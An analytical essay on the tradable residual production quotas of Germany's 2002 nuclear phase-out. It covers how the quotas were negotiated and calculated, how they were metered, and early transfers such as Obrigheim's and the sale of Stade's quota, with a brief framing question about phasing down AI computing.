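# Tradable residual production quotas in Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out, and whether they could phase down AI computing

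## Why Germany limited its reactors' output instead of paying to close them

Germany decided to give up nuclear power without buying out the companies that owned the reactors. On 14 June 2000 the federal government and four utilities initialled an agreement, usually known as the nuclear consensus, that gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce before it had to close. The German term for this amount is *Reststrommenge* (residual electricity volume), shortened here to "quota". Operators could move quota between plants within certain limits. The scheme became law in April 2002 as part of the Atomic Energy Act. A government that wanted to curb AI computing would face a comparable problem, since the chips are expensive, lawful and already running.

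The quotas were set in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. The Environment Ministry's annex to the agreement, *Reststrommengen (netto) für die einzelnen KKW* (2000), lists a quota for each reactor and a total of 2,623.30 TWh. The total is about sixteen times what Germany's reactors generated in a good year of the 1990s.

### Reactors with no closing date

Nineteen reactors were running in 2000. A twentieth, Mülheim-Kärlich, was finished but idle because a court had annulled its first construction licence. Four groups negotiated with the government: VEBA, VIAG, RWE and Energie Baden-Württemberg (EnBW). They owned most of the shares in these plants, so they could speak for nearly the whole industry even though some reactors had several owners. VEBA and VIAG merged to form E.ON that same year. Shared ownership continued after the negotiations. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's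 *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), a German Constitutional Court ruling on a later change to the phase-out, describes the Krümmel reactor as owned half by E.ON and half by the Swedish state company Vattenfall, and RWE as holding 75% of the companies that ran two reactors at Gundremmingen.

Each operator held an open-ended licence under the Atomic Energy Act and could run its reactor for as long as the reactor was profitable and met the safety requirements. According to *Auswirkungen der Vereinbarung über den Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie auf die Energiepolitik* (2000), a report by the government of the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein, that government had wanted to leave nuclear power since 1988, but existing law allowed it to shut a plant only over a safety deficiency. A general phase-out needed a majority in the federal parliament.

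Article 14 of the German constitution requires compensation for an expropriation, but Parliament may limit how owners use their property, normally without compensation, if the burden is proportionate. It was unclear which of these an end date for a reactor would be. Lawyers also disagreed on whether the operating licence was property. *Der Atomausstieg* (Schneehain 2005), a dissertation on the constitutional law of the phase-out, discusses positions on both sides. The Constitutional Court settled much of this only in 2016, long after the negotiations of 2000. It held that a public licence is generally not property and that the quotas were not property in their own right, though they shared in the protection of the plants whose use they governed.

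### A phase-out "free of compensation"

The Bundestag, the federal parliament, unanimously passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1959 with the stated purpose of promoting nuclear power. Support fell after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and in 1986 the Social Democrats (SPD) resolved at their party congress in Nuremberg to abandon the technology. They were in opposition federally, but they governed several of the states that supervised reactors, and those states fought with the federal government over how to enforce the Act. *Rechtsprobleme der Strommengenübertragung Gemäß § 7 Abs. 1b bis 1d AtGesetz* (Wieland 2007), a legal opinion for the Environment Ministry, recounts how the operators came to fear for investments worth billions. The operators also had reason to talk because forecasts of electricity demand had proved too high and nobody was building reactors in Germany any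 more. In talks that began in 1993, the participants agreed to limit the reactors' lifetimes but never negotiated how long they should be.

The SPD and the Greens won the election of September 1998. Their coalition agreement, SPD and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Aufbruch und Erneuerung* (1998), planned to amend the Act quickly, then seek a consensus with the utilities in talks, and then pass a law ending nuclear power "entschädigungsfrei" (without compensation) by putting time limits on the licences. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), the bill that later put the agreement into law, gives the coalition's reasons. It concedes that German plants were safe by international standards, but argues that nobody could rule out an accident with large releases of radioactivity, that no country had solved the disposal of highly radioactive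 waste, and that society should tolerate the remaining risk only for a limited time.

Wieland notes, citing two other lawyers, that the operators threatened to claim billions in compensation if the government acted by statute alone. To avoid paying, the government tried to choose a reactor lifetime long enough to survive in court, and it also got the owners to agree.

### From a draft contract to a working group

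The quick amendment never reached parliament. The Environment Ministry wrote a draft in late autumn 1998, but the ministries could not agree on it. In December, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder met the heads of the four groups, and their discussion already contained the outline of the later bargain. The executives accepted that politicians would decide on nuclear power and that this government meant to end it. Schröder conceded that their investments deserved protection and raised the prospect of adequate remaining lifetimes for the reactors.

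In January 1999, the environment ministry under Jürgen Trittin, a Green, presented a bill that would have banned contracts for reprocessing spent fuel from the start of 2000. According to ATOMICA (1999), a Japanese encyclopaedia of nuclear energy, the bill drew a strong reaction inside and outside Germany, and the first round of formal consensus talks took place on 26 January.

In June 1999 Economics Minister Werner Müller, who had come from industry, proposed a public-law contract between the government and the operators in place of a statute. It would settle the main questions of the phase-out, including the standard lifetime of a reactor. Politicians and companies resisted, and lawyers raised constitutional doubts. The Chancellor and the utilities did not negotiate over Müller's draft when they next met, on 22 June.

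The talks that followed produced the idea of limiting how much electricity the reactors could generate instead of how many years they could run. On 4 February 2000, Schröder and the companies set up a small working group to draft a settlement. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the head of the Chancellery, led the government's side, with state secretaries from the environment and economics ministries. Each of the four companies sent one representative.

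Much of the argument was still about how long the reactors could run. According to the state government of Schleswig-Holstein, which wanted a faster exit, the utilities insisted on 35 years of operation until the end, while legal experts had told the government that courts would uphold a term of less than 30. The two sides settled on 32 calendar years as the basis for each quota. The state government's confidence about the courts deserves some caution, given its preference for a faster exit. But it defended the compromise, because a law passed without the companies' consent would have spent years in litigation. It also thought that public opinion had weakened the utilities' bargaining position. In a survey from early 2000, 76% of respondents favoured leaving nuclear power as quickly as possible, more than half of them without reservation.

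The working group's members initialled the agreement on 14 June 2000. Nine days later a Green party congress backed the government's course with 64.4% of the vote, a clearer majority than the magazine Blätter had expected after months of quarrelling in the party (*Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesregierung und den Energieversorgungsunternehmen vom 14. Juni 2000*, 2000). The government and the utilities did not formally sign the agreement until the government had a draft law to show. Schneehain dates the signing to 11 June 2001. The Bundestag passed the law that December, and it is dated 22 April 2002.

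### Why the operators preferred terawatt-hours

A lifetime set in years runs out whether or not the reactor is running. Repairs can stop a plant for months, and so can a regulator. The operators had spent a decade dealing with state governments that wanted their reactors shut. With a fixed closing date, every month of delay over a permit or a restart would have taken away a month of operation, and the authority responsible would have lost nothing. A production quota avoids this because a plant uses none of it while shut down.

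Brunsbüttel, a reactor on the Elbe, had a quota of 47.67 TWh. Schleswig-Holstein's state government calculated that this would last 7.1 years from the start of 2000 if the reactor ran continuously at full power, producing about 6.7 TWh a year. If the reactor then stood idle for a year, an owner with a fixed term of 7.1 years would lose those 6.7 TWh for good. Under the quota, the owner would keep the right to produce them, and the reactor would close a year later. The outage would still cost the owner money, since the staff would need paying and the revenue would be delayed.

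By limiting output instead of paying to close reactors, the government gave up certainty about when nuclear power would end. The 2002 law set no final year, and none could be calculated from the list of quotas. According to the Deutscher Bundestag bill, closing dates did not need to be fixed rigidly, and the average lifetime would not exceed 32 years in any case. I think any operator would have called the second claim too strong, because a reactor with long outages could run past 32 years with quota left. The scheme did cap the total amount of electricity the reactors could generate and therefore, roughly, the amount of additional spent fuel.

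Volumes were also attractive because companies could transfer them. The utilities hoped to concentrate production in their more profitable plants, and the government hoped this would lead some older reactors to close early.

### What each side gave

The utilities did not endorse the phase-out. In the text the federal government published (Bundesregierung, 2000), they "respect" its decision to end nuclear power, and both sides record that they still disagree about the technology. The companies accepted a limit on reactors that previously had none, and agreed to regular safety reviews, an end to shipments for reprocessing by July 2005, and financial cover of 5 billion Deutschmarks per plant for accident liability, ten times the previous maximum. They "took note" of the government's plan to ban new reactors, which affected them little because nobody intended to build one in the next ten or twenty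 years. RWE withdrew its licence application for Mülheim-Kärlich and its lawsuit for damages over that plant, and received a quota of 107.25 TWh to use at other reactors.

In return, the government guaranteed the undisturbed operation of every plant that met the legal requirements. It promised not to initiate changes to the safety standard or the thinking behind it, and not to discriminate against nuclear power through one-sided measures, including taxes. It also made commitments on spent fuel, because disruption there could have stopped a reactor. Until the operators had built storage sites at or near their plants, they could continue transporting spent fuel to the existing stores if they met the legal conditions. The companies estimated that a storage site cost about 50 million Deutschmarks. It made a reactor independent of those transports, which protesters had targeted for years.

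The agreement deals with money mainly in one sentence of its introduction, which states the parties' shared assumption that neither the agreement nor its implementation would lead to compensation claims between them. The parties probably had to word this softly. Wieland does not read it as a waiver, partly because a waiver would need clearer language and partly because company boards that gave up such claims outright would have run risks under company law.

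The quotas themselves gave better protection against claims. In the reasons for the bill, the drafters argued that 32 years allowed owners to recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit, so the law defined the limits of property and did so proportionately. They added that early closure would spare owners some of the refits that ageing reactors need. The bill contains no plant-by-plant calculation of costs and profits to support the argument, which rested mainly on the companies' acceptance of the result as economically tolerable. This reasoning is a little circular, and it was weaker for shareholders who had not taken part in the negotiations. The drafters said only that they saw no reason to judge those shareholders' case differently.

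### A gentlemen's agreement

Wieland concluded that neither side could have sued on the agreement. The Environment Ministry had deliberately avoided a public-law contract, and a glossary it issued in 2000 described the consensus, in English, as a "Gentlemen's Agreement". The government also could not have bound parliament, which remained free to change the Atomic Energy Act or to allow nuclear power again. The Constitutional Court took a similar view in February 2002, in a dispute over the reactor Biblis A. It classed the understandings between the federal government and RWE as informal action. The ministry's declaration on the reactor was an annex to the agreement, and the court wrote that no sensible person would "tie a rope" to such statements of intent.

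Two of the judges dissented because, in their view, the government had negotiated directly with an operator over how it would use its licence. Dieter Sellner and Gerald Hennenhöfer also disagreed, treating the consensus as a contract in a 2006 opinion for the Economics Ministry. Hennenhöfer had himself initialled the consensus for VIAG. Neither opinion came from a disinterested client, since Wieland was writing for the Environment Ministry, which by then was in dispute with the operators. But the court's majority and most of the legal literature supported Wieland's position on this point.

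The consensus still held politically for some years. When the SPD formed a coalition with the conservative CDU and CSU in 2005, the partners disagreed about nuclear power and wrote in their coalition treaty that they therefore could not change the agreement or the law based on it.

Lawyers can use the agreement of June 2000 alongside the parliamentary papers to establish what parliament meant by the 2002 law, because the reasons for the bill state that the law implements the agreement. Sometimes they need the agreement because the reasons contain a mistake. According to one passage that Wieland quotes from the reasons, the law protects safety by generally excluding transfers of quota from old reactors to new ones. The drafters had reversed the rule, since the agreement treated transfers from older plants to newer ones as the normal case and required special consent for transfers in the opposite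 direction.

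## How each reactor's quota was calculated and used up

To turn the 32-year standard lifetime into terawatt-hours, the negotiators used one short formula for every plant:

quota = remaining years × reference volume × 1.055

The remaining years are the part of a reactor's 32-year standard lifetime left on 1 January 2000. The reference volume measures what the reactor produced in a good year of the 1990s. The factor 1.055 adds 5.5% on the assumption that the reactors would produce more in future than in the past.

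### What went into the formula

The 32 years ran from the start of commercial operation, and the annex from the Bundesumweltministerium gives the remainder to the day. Reactors generate electricity during some months of testing before that, and these months did not count towards the 32 years. Obrigheim, the oldest plant, was an exception. It had entered commercial operation on 1 April 1969, so its 32 years would have ended in the spring of 2001, and the parties gave it a transitional period until the end of 2002.

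The parties set each reactor's reference volume at the average of its five highest annual outputs between 1990 and 1999. The five lowest years did not count, so an owner did not lose quota because of a long repair or a regulator's shutdown order in that decade. For example, a reactor that produced 10 TWh in each of five years and 6 TWh in each of the other five would have a reference volume of 10 TWh, although its average for the decade would be 8 TWh.

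The parties gave three reasons for adding 5.5%, according to the text published by the Bundesregierung. Operators were still making technical improvements, some were raising the power of their reactors, and the liberalisation of the electricity market had changed how much capacity they had to hold in reserve to keep the grid stable. A reactor held partly in reserve produces less than it could, so a smaller reserve requirement would increase output. These reasons are plausible, but the parties applied the same 5.5% to every reactor, although they expected higher power at only some of them. The addition totalled about 131 TWh across the fleet, more than eleven years of output from one of the largest plants.

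### Emsland worked through

The Emsland reactor began operating commercially on 20 June 1988. Its 32 years of operation would therefore have ended on 20 June 2020, about 20.47 years after the count began. Its quota was 230.07 TWh.

The published documents give the reference volume only for the fleet as a whole, so Emsland's has to be calculated backwards from its quota. Dividing the quota of 230.07 TWh by the 20.47 years the reactor had left gives 11.24 TWh, the annual output that the formula assumed. Dividing that by 1.055 removes the 5.5% increase that the parties assumed and leaves a reference volume of about 10.65 TWh, Emsland's average annual output in its five best years of the 1990s. The assumed increase accounts for 12 TWh of the quota, a little over a year of operation.

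The same calculation works for the other reactors. The quotas and starting dates in the table come from Annex 3 to the Atomic Energy Act, as printed in Lexmea's online edition of the statute, *Atomgesetz*. The last two columns are back-calculations.

| Reactor | Start of commercial operation | Quota from 1 January 2000 (TWh net) | Years left | Implied reference volume (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
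| Obrigheim | 1 April 1969 | 8.70 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Stade | 19 May 1972 | 23.18 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Biblis A | 26 February 1975 | 62.00 | 7.15 | 8.22 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 1 December 1976 | 57.35 | 8.92 | 6.10 |
| Biblis B | 31 January 1977 | 81.46 | 9.08 | 8.50 |
| Brunsbüttel | 9 February 1977 | 47.67 | 9.11 | 4.96 |
| Isar 1 | 21 March 1979 | 78.35 | 11.22 | 6.62 |
| Unterweser | 6 September 1979 | 117.98 | 11.68 | 9.57 |
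| Philippsburg 1 | 26 March 1980 | 87.14 | 12.23 | 6.75 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | 17 June 1982 | 150.03 | 14.46 | 9.84 |
| Krümmel | 28 March 1984 | 158.22 | 16.24 | 9.24 |
| Gundremmingen B | 19 July 1984 | 160.92 | 16.55 | 9.22 |
| Philippsburg 2 | 18 April 1985 | 198.61 | 17.29 | 10.89 |
| Grohnde | 1 February 1985 | 200.90 | 17.08 | 11.15 |
| Gundremmingen C | 18 January 1985 | 168.35 | 17.05 | 9.36 |
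| Brokdorf | 22 December 1986 | 217.88 | 18.97 | 10.89 |
| Isar 2 | 9 April 1988 | 231.21 | 20.27 | 10.81 |
| Emsland | 20 June 1988 | 230.07 | 20.47 | 10.65 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 15 April 1989 | 236.04 | 21.28 | 10.51 |
| Nineteen running reactors | | 2,516.06 | | 161.0 |
| Mülheim-Kärlich | | 107.25 | | |
| Total | | 2,623.31 | | |

The annex of June 2000 gives both totals as 0.01 TWh lower, apparently because of rounding. The individual quotas are identical.

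The back-calculated reference volumes add up to 161.03 TWh a year, which nearly matches the 160.99 TWh the agreement gives for the whole fleet. The totals are this close only if Obrigheim had three full years left, so the parties must have used the transitional period to calculate its quota. With the 1.25 years left under the standard lifetime, the sum would be nearly 165 TWh.

Younger plants held most of the quota. The four newest reactors had 36% of the running fleet's total, while the six oldest had 11% between them. The owner of an old reactor therefore had only a few years of output to use or transfer.

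The formula gave Brunsbüttel a low quota for its capacity. Its implied reference volume, the average of its five best years, is 4.96 TWh, but the plant could produce about 6.7 TWh a year at full power. This suggests that it did not have five good years in the 1990s. With the 5.5% added, the quota allowed 5.23 TWh for each remaining year of the standard lifetime, so at full power it would run out after only 7.1 years, two years before that lifetime ended.

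### How long the quotas would last

The formula assumed that the nineteen running reactors would together produce 160.99 × 1.055, or 169.8 TWh, a year. At that rate, their combined quota of 2,516 TWh would last 14.8 years. This average gives more weight to larger reactors, and no single plant had to close after 14.8 years.

The reactors actually produced less in 2000, the first year of the count. DVG's *Kraftwerks- und Bezugsleistung Ende 2000*, a statistical sheet from the association of German grid companies, gives their net output that year as 159.3 TWh. This is consistent with the rest of the sheet, where the rows for public supply add up to the printed total of 497.4 TWh and 159.3 TWh is the stated 30.2% of all the electricity available. The figure may be slightly low, because the association accounts for industry and the railways separately and a reactor could have supplied them directly.

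At the 2000 rate of 159.3 TWh a year, the quotas would last 15.8 years, a year longer than the formula assumed. Nearly all of that extra year comes from the 5.5% addition, without which the quotas would have lasted 15.0 years, close to what the 32-year lifetime implied. Basing the quotas on the five best years made little difference because the fleet as a whole was already producing almost as much as in its best years.

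The assumed output of 169.8 TWh a year was demanding. The sheet lists 20,984 megawatts of nuclear capacity, which would have produced about 184 TWh in 2000 if it had all run at full power without a break. The reactors achieved 86% of that maximum. To reach the assumed output in an ordinary year, they would have needed 92%, even though reactors have to stop for refuelling and maintenance. Raising their power further would have made the target easier to reach. One year of output cannot show whether the parties overestimated long-run production, but if they did, the error favoured the operators, who would take longer to use up the same quota.

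### Counting the electricity

The quotas are net figures, so they exclude the electricity a plant uses for its own pumps and other equipment. Under the bill that the Bundestag received in September 2001, an operator had to measure production with an approved and calibrated meter, subject to ordinary German calibration law. It had to install and maintain the meter so that it measured correctly and its display was readable. Every year an expert organisation had to inspect the meter, and an auditor had to check and certify the year's production within a month.

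Each month, the operator reported the previous month's output to the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, and had one week to report any transfer of quota. The Office published each reactor's annual production and remaining quota in the Federal Gazette, the government's official journal. Once a reactor had less than six months of expected operation left, the Office had to publish its production monthly.

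Electricity generated before the law came into force also counted against the quotas. Each operator's first monthly report had to include an audited figure for everything the reactor had generated since 1 January 2000. The time parliament took to pass the law therefore did not increase the total that reactors could generate. The fleet used about 6% of its quotas in 2000.

The drafters expected the Office for Radiation Protection to process the monthly reports with its existing staff, and they allowed at most half a post for its other new duties, paid for from fees. The task was small because there were only nineteen plants, all well known to the authorities, and a single product that the industry already measured. The operators chose and paid the experts and auditors who checked them. BASE's *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a page by the federal office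 that later kept the records, describes the same arrangement in practice. The bill allowed the Office for Radiation Protection to fine a company for using an uncalibrated meter, neglecting the annual checks, or submitting late or incorrect reports.

When a reactor had produced its quota, adjusted for any transfers, its right to generate electricity ended automatically. No authority had to order the closure, so an operator could not delay it by challenging an order, and a regulator could not bring it forward by issuing one early. The company lost only the right to generate electricity. It still owned the plant, with its radioactive material, and needed a separate licence to decommission the plant.

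### No closing date and no annual limit

The negotiators used the 32-year operating life to calculate the quotas, but it did not bind anyone afterwards. Emsland could legally run until June 2020 if it produced the assumed 11.24 TWh every year, until the summer of 2021 at its reference volume of 10.65 TWh a year, or until the summer of 2025 at 9 TWh a year.

The law also set no annual limit, so Brunsbüttel's owners did not need permission to use their quota faster than the formula had assumed. An operator that raised a reactor's power could sell more electricity each year, but the total stayed the same, so the reactor would close sooner. With a fixed closing date, the extra output would have increased the total.

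This gave operators a reason to think about timing, since they could not save a kilowatt-hour generated in a year of low prices and sell it later. However, holding back production was expensive because a nuclear plant costs nearly as much to keep ready as it does to run. It made sense for most operators to keep generating in most years, though some later made their quotas last longer, more because of politics than electricity prices.

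The bill did give operators two ways to choose a closing date. Each reactor had a deadline for its next safety review, for example the end of 2000 for Stade and the end of 2009 for Emsland. An operator could avoid the review by making a binding declaration to close the reactor within three years of the deadline. It could also apply for an exemption from building a storage site for spent fuel if it undertook to close the reactor before July 2005. In both cases the right to generate ended on the date the operator had named, even if quota remained. These options suited old plants whose owners no longer wanted to invest in them.

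The production volumes were awkward for politicians who had promised a closing date. In April 2000 Kerstin Müller, who led the Greens in the Bundestag, said the last reactor would go offline in 18 years, which meant 2018. Two months later the negotiators agreed to a standard lifetime that, for Neckarwestheim 2, ended in April 2021. Even that date assumed that the reactor would produce exactly as much as the formula specified and receive no quota from another plant.

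### The dispute over generosity

The day after the deal, Otto Majewski, who headed the utility Bayernwerk and the industry association Deutsches Atomforum, said the industry had achieved its aim of continuing to use its reactors on economically acceptable terms. He added that the government could have done the plants lasting harm. Gert Maichel, speaking for the industry in the weekly Jungle World, said the agreed volumes were almost exactly equal to all the electricity German reactors had generated up to then, which would put the industry only halfway through its total nuclear output.

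Opponents of nuclear power largely agreed with the industry about what had happened, but were angry about it. Stay (2000) argued in *Strahlendes Ende*, an article from the anti-nuclear movement, that the government had secured the reactors' future and received only symbolic concessions in return.

Stay mainly objected that the quotas were falsely described as allowing 32 years of operation. He cited the uncounted test operation, the use of the five best years, the 5.5% and the volume for Mülheim-Kärlich, which he put at eleven "virtual" years of operation. He wrote that the reactors would average 32 years only if a year had 400 days, and that they would actually run for almost 35, the figure the utilities had brought to the negotiations.

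Stay's claim that test operation could add up to a year and a half is credible for some plants. The annex to the agreement gives 1977 as the year Isar 1 started up, but its 32 years began only in March 1979. His total of "almost 35" years is more doubtful. At their 2000 output, the running reactors would use up their own quotas after an average of about 33 years, or about 33.7 with the Mülheim-Kärlich volume added. To reach 35, they would have had to produce less each year. Stay assumed that they produced electricity on just under eight days in ten. If that means 80% of their maximum output, they would generate about 147 TWh a year, and the total of 2,623 TWh would last three years longer than the formula implied. In 2000, however, they had reached 86%. Almost 35 years was therefore possible, especially for a reactor with a long test phase, but it was at the high end.

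He also quoted the Financial Times Deutschland, which expected the newer plants to produce cheap electricity until nearly the middle of the century. To run Emsland from 2020 until the end of 2044 at the assumed rate, its owners would have needed about 275 TWh more, roughly the combined original quotas of Stade, Biblis A, Biblis B, Neckarwestheim 1 and Brunsbüttel (272 TWh). All five would have had to stop on the first day of the count to extend the life of one reactor. The newspaper was right that no date in the law ruled this out, but a power company would have been unlikely to do it.

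The government defended the figure of 32 years. Chancellor Schröder converted the 2,623 TWh into years on the night of the deal, and the Greens pointed out that the result was close to the 30 years they had demanded. They argued that nobody would understand if the whole consensus failed over two years. This was a reasonable answer for anyone who accepted the conversion, but it did not address Stay's complaint that the conversion itself was wrong.

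The government had a better reply to the charge that the deal protected the reactors, because it had never hidden this. The Act's new purpose, as printed in juris' *Atomgesetz* (1959), a consolidated text from 2006, is to end commercial nuclear power in an orderly way and to ensure orderly operation until then. The drafters gave both aims equal rank because the constitution protected existing plants. They also described the exit as practically irreversible and decided for that reason that the law's effects needed no later review.

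In October 2000 Environment Minister Trittin claimed that the consensus was already having the desired effect, after E.ON and RWE had announced that they would shut several power stations, including the Stade reactor. Marsen (2000) disputed this in *Eon macht das Licht aus*, attributing the closures to surplus capacity because the companies were also shutting almost a dozen gas and coal plants. Stay had similarly argued in June that small reactors with large workforces could not compete as electricity prices fell. According to Stay, Trittin had joked that Stade and Obrigheim were still running only because he was minister, meaning that the companies needed them as bargaining chips.

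E.ON probably wanted to close Stade because of market conditions. The consensus still made the closure less costly, because E.ON could transfer the unused part of Stade's 23.18 TWh quota to a newer reactor.

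## Which reactors could receive quota, and the first transfers

Three sentences in section 7(1b) of the Atomic Energy Act set the rules for moving quota between reactors. They compare the two reactors only by the date each began commercial operation.

### Three sentences on transfers

The first sentence lets an operator move all or part of a reactor's quota to a reactor that began commercial operation later. For such a transfer, the Bundestag bill required only a notification to the Federal Office for Radiation Protection. Companies did not have to disclose a price or give reasons, and no authority had to compare the condition of the two plants.

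The second sentence covers transfers from newer to older reactors. These required the Environment Ministry's consent, which it could give only in agreement with the Chancellery and the Economics Ministry, so any of the three could block a transfer. The sentence sets no criteria for the decision, and the companies later took the ministry to court over it.

The third sentence waived the need for consent if the operator shut the newer reactor permanently and had applied for a licence to decommission it. The agreement of June 2000 had required only that the newer plant close at the same time, so the application gave the authorities firmer evidence that the closure was final. In theory, a company could close a modern reactor and transfer all its remaining quota to an old one, but no operator had done so by the end of 2010.

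Between any two reactors, quota could always move freely from the older to the younger. Obrigheim, the oldest, could give quota to every other plant but needed consent to receive any, and the reverse was true of Neckarwestheim 2, the youngest. Biblis B began commercial operation only nine days before Brunsbüttel, but it could pass quota to Brunsbüttel by notification, while a transfer back needed the agreement of three government departments. Using dates had the advantage that nobody could dispute them, although a nine-day difference cannot have made Brunsbüttel safer than Biblis B.

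The companies lost some influence when the agreement became law. Under the original text, which Wieland quotes, a monitoring group with three members from the companies and three from the government had to agree to any transfer of quota from a newer reactor to an older one. This was the only formal decision the group had to make, and the statute gave it to the government alone.

The parties to the agreement also expected quota to move, as a rule, from smaller plants to larger ones. They set no procedure for this, and the drafters left it out of the statute. Quota could therefore move from Biblis B to Brunsbüttel, even though Brunsbüttel produced little more than half as much electricity in a good year. The omission probably made little difference, because the parties had used size and age as rough signs of profitability, and the companies already knew which of their plants made money.

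### What each side expected

A company that closed a small, old plant and ran a larger one for longer could save the small plant's wages and repair costs without giving up any output. The bill's drafters expected the companies to negotiate the most economical remaining lifetimes among themselves.

The government hoped older reactors would close early, which it believed would reduce the overall risk from nuclear power. Total output would stay the same, so any safety gain depended on the newer reactors being better protected.

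The Bundestag took up this argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 14 December, the day it passed the law, it also adopted a resolution on general risks, such as terrorism and material fatigue, that did not yet pose an acute danger at any particular plant. In the resolution, it called the quotas a suitable response because operators could shut down older plants early and transfer their remaining quotas.

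Wieland collected the technical evidence for treating newer reactors as safer. In October 2001 the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the government, reported on how well German plants would withstand an aircraft crash. Plants with a first construction licence issued after 1973 had to survive the accidental impact of a fast military jet at 774 km/h. Older plants had less protection, and the amount varied by plant. Wieland also cites the engineering hours spent on reactors, which rose from about 1 million for Biblis A in 1970 to about 3.8 million for Grafenrheinfeld in 1976. The hours are weaker evidence, because part of the increase came from having to prove more to the regulator.

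Owners could refit an old reactor, but its basic design stayed the same, and the authorities could order only refits that were technically feasible and proportionate to their cost. During the parliamentary hearings, the environment ministry of the state of Hesse objected that operating experience gave no sign that ageing had made plants less safe. This answered the worry about fatigue but not the one about aircraft crashes, because a reactor's thinner walls are part of its original design.

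### Obrigheim

By the end of 2009, no company had transferred quota from an older reactor to a newer one. Federal Office for Radiation Protection figures in *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2009* (Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues, 2010) show only one completed transfer, to Obrigheim, the oldest reactor.

Obrigheim's own quota of 8.70 TWh would have lasted until about the spring of 2003 at the rate the plant was running. Its owner, EnBW, applied to transfer more from Neckarwestheim 2, the country's youngest reactor. In October 2002 EnBW's chairman, Gerhard Goll, defended the application in the press release *The transfer of electricity volumes to the Obrigheim nuclear power station* (2002).

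Goll mainly argued that Obrigheim already had a working store for spent fuel. The consensus was meant to replace transports with on-site storage, and he doubted that the stores planned elsewhere would be ready by 2005. He added that only existing coal plants could replace Obrigheim's output for the time being, which would increase carbon dioxide emissions. A transfer only changes when and where a given amount of nuclear electricity is generated, so the emissions argument depended on Germany having cleaner alternatives by the time Neckarwestheim 2 closed. He also said that EnBW had upgraded the plant extensively and that inspections had dispelled the fear that its pressure vessel was brittle.

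He also argued that taking quota from the youngest reactor, Neckarwestheim 2, would shorten the use of nuclear power in Germany. It would have brought the final closing date forward slightly, but increased the reactors' combined operating time by about a year and a half. Neckarwestheim 2 generated about 10.5 TWh a year, so giving up 5.5 TWh, the amount Obrigheim eventually received, would have closed it about six months earlier. Obrigheim generated only about 2.65 TWh a year and needed two years to produce the same amount.

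Goll's remaining argument was political. He said he and Chancellor Schröder had reached an agreement based on the fuel store, confirmed on 10 April 2002, twelve days before the date of the new Act. He was confident that Schröder would keep his word and persuade his coalition partner, the Greens. Schröder needed their support because, under the statute, his office could block a transfer but only the Environment Ministry, which the Greens ran, could grant one.

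EnBW got its transfer from a different reactor. Bredberg and colleagues record that Obrigheim received 5,499.89 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 5.5 TWh, from Philippsburg 1, which was also an EnBW reactor. Philippsburg 1 had begun commercial operation in 1980 and kept running after the transfer, so the exception for closures did not apply and the ministry must have consented. It probably consented between October 2002, when Goll was still arguing his case, and the following spring, when Obrigheim would otherwise have run out of quota.

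Obrigheim stopped on 11 May 2005, 36 years after it began commercial operation, with no quota left. The recorded amount is 0.11 GWh short of 5.5 TWh, a difference of about twenty minutes of the plant's output. Presumably EnBW was granted the full 5.5 TWh and the Office counted only what the reactor used.

The transfer extended Obrigheim's operation by about 25 months and shortened Philippsburg 1's by about ten. With Philippsburg 1 as the donor, Goll's point about ending nuclear power sooner no longer held, since several other reactors were due to run long after it closed. The change still made some sense for a government that wanted older plants to close, because Philippsburg 1 was in the older half of the fleet and would now close earlier than planned.

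### Stade's leftover quota

Stade stopped generating on 14 November 2003 with 4,785.53 GWh of its quota unused, about a year of its normal output. E.ON kept this quota for six and a half years. It did not lapse when the reactor closed or when decommissioning formally began in September 2005.

In May 2010 E.ON sold the whole amount to RWE for Biblis A. RWE announced that this would run a reactor of that size at full power for around six months, and that the two companies would keep the terms confidential. *E.ON Has Right To Reclaim Nuclear Power Quota Sold To RWE* (2010), an item on the Greek energy news site energia.gr, says the press had reported a price in the hundreds of millions of euros, which neither company confirmed. Even €100 million would have meant about 2.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour RWE was allowed to generate, before fuel and staff costs.

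The deal was partly a loan, because E.ON kept the right to reclaim the same amount of quota. Its chief executive, Johannes Teyssen, said it would do so if this made economic and strategic sense. Because Biblis A was the oldest reactor still running, the statute would have let RWE transfer quota from it to any working E.ON reactor with a simple notification.

RWE said it bought the quota for Biblis A to avoid a "point of no return" before the government's new nuclear policy was ready. The parties that won the federal election of September 2009 had promised to extend the reactors' lives, but nobody expected a decision before October 2010. Biblis A's 32-year standard lifetime had ended in February 2007, and it still had quota only because it had produced so little. It generated nothing in 2007 and stood idle for ten months of 2009. World Nuclear News' *RWE protects nuclear plant from early shutdown*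 attributes the remaining quota to long upgrades and running at reduced power.

The figures suggest that the danger was real. Biblis A began 2010 with 4.20 TWh of its own quota. *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2010* (Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) puts its generation that year at 4.68 TWh, so it used 0.48 TWh of the quota RWE had bought. At an even rate of production, it would have used up its own quota in late November, about three weeks before the law giving the reactors larger quotas took effect on 14 December. RWE could also have bridged the gap by generating a tenth less over the year, but in May it could not know how long it would have to wait for a larger quota.

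### The oldest reactor as the newer one

The Office for Radiation Protection correctly classed the Stade sale as a transfer from an older reactor to a newer one, since Stade was almost three years older than Biblis A. RWE therefore needed no one's consent to extend the life of Biblis A, even though by 2010 it was, as energia.gr noted, the oldest reactor in operation and one of the next due to close.

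The sale of Stade's quota to RWE did not bring forward the closure of any running reactor, since Stade had already been shut for years. A defender of the rule could reply that it had still worked as intended, because an older plant had closed early and a newer one was using up its quota. But if RWE had not bought the quota, E.ON could have used it later at a much younger plant. The technical argument for old-to-new transfers was also weak here, because engineers were already working on Biblis A in 1970, which puts it with Stade on the less protected side of the Reactor Safety Commission's line.

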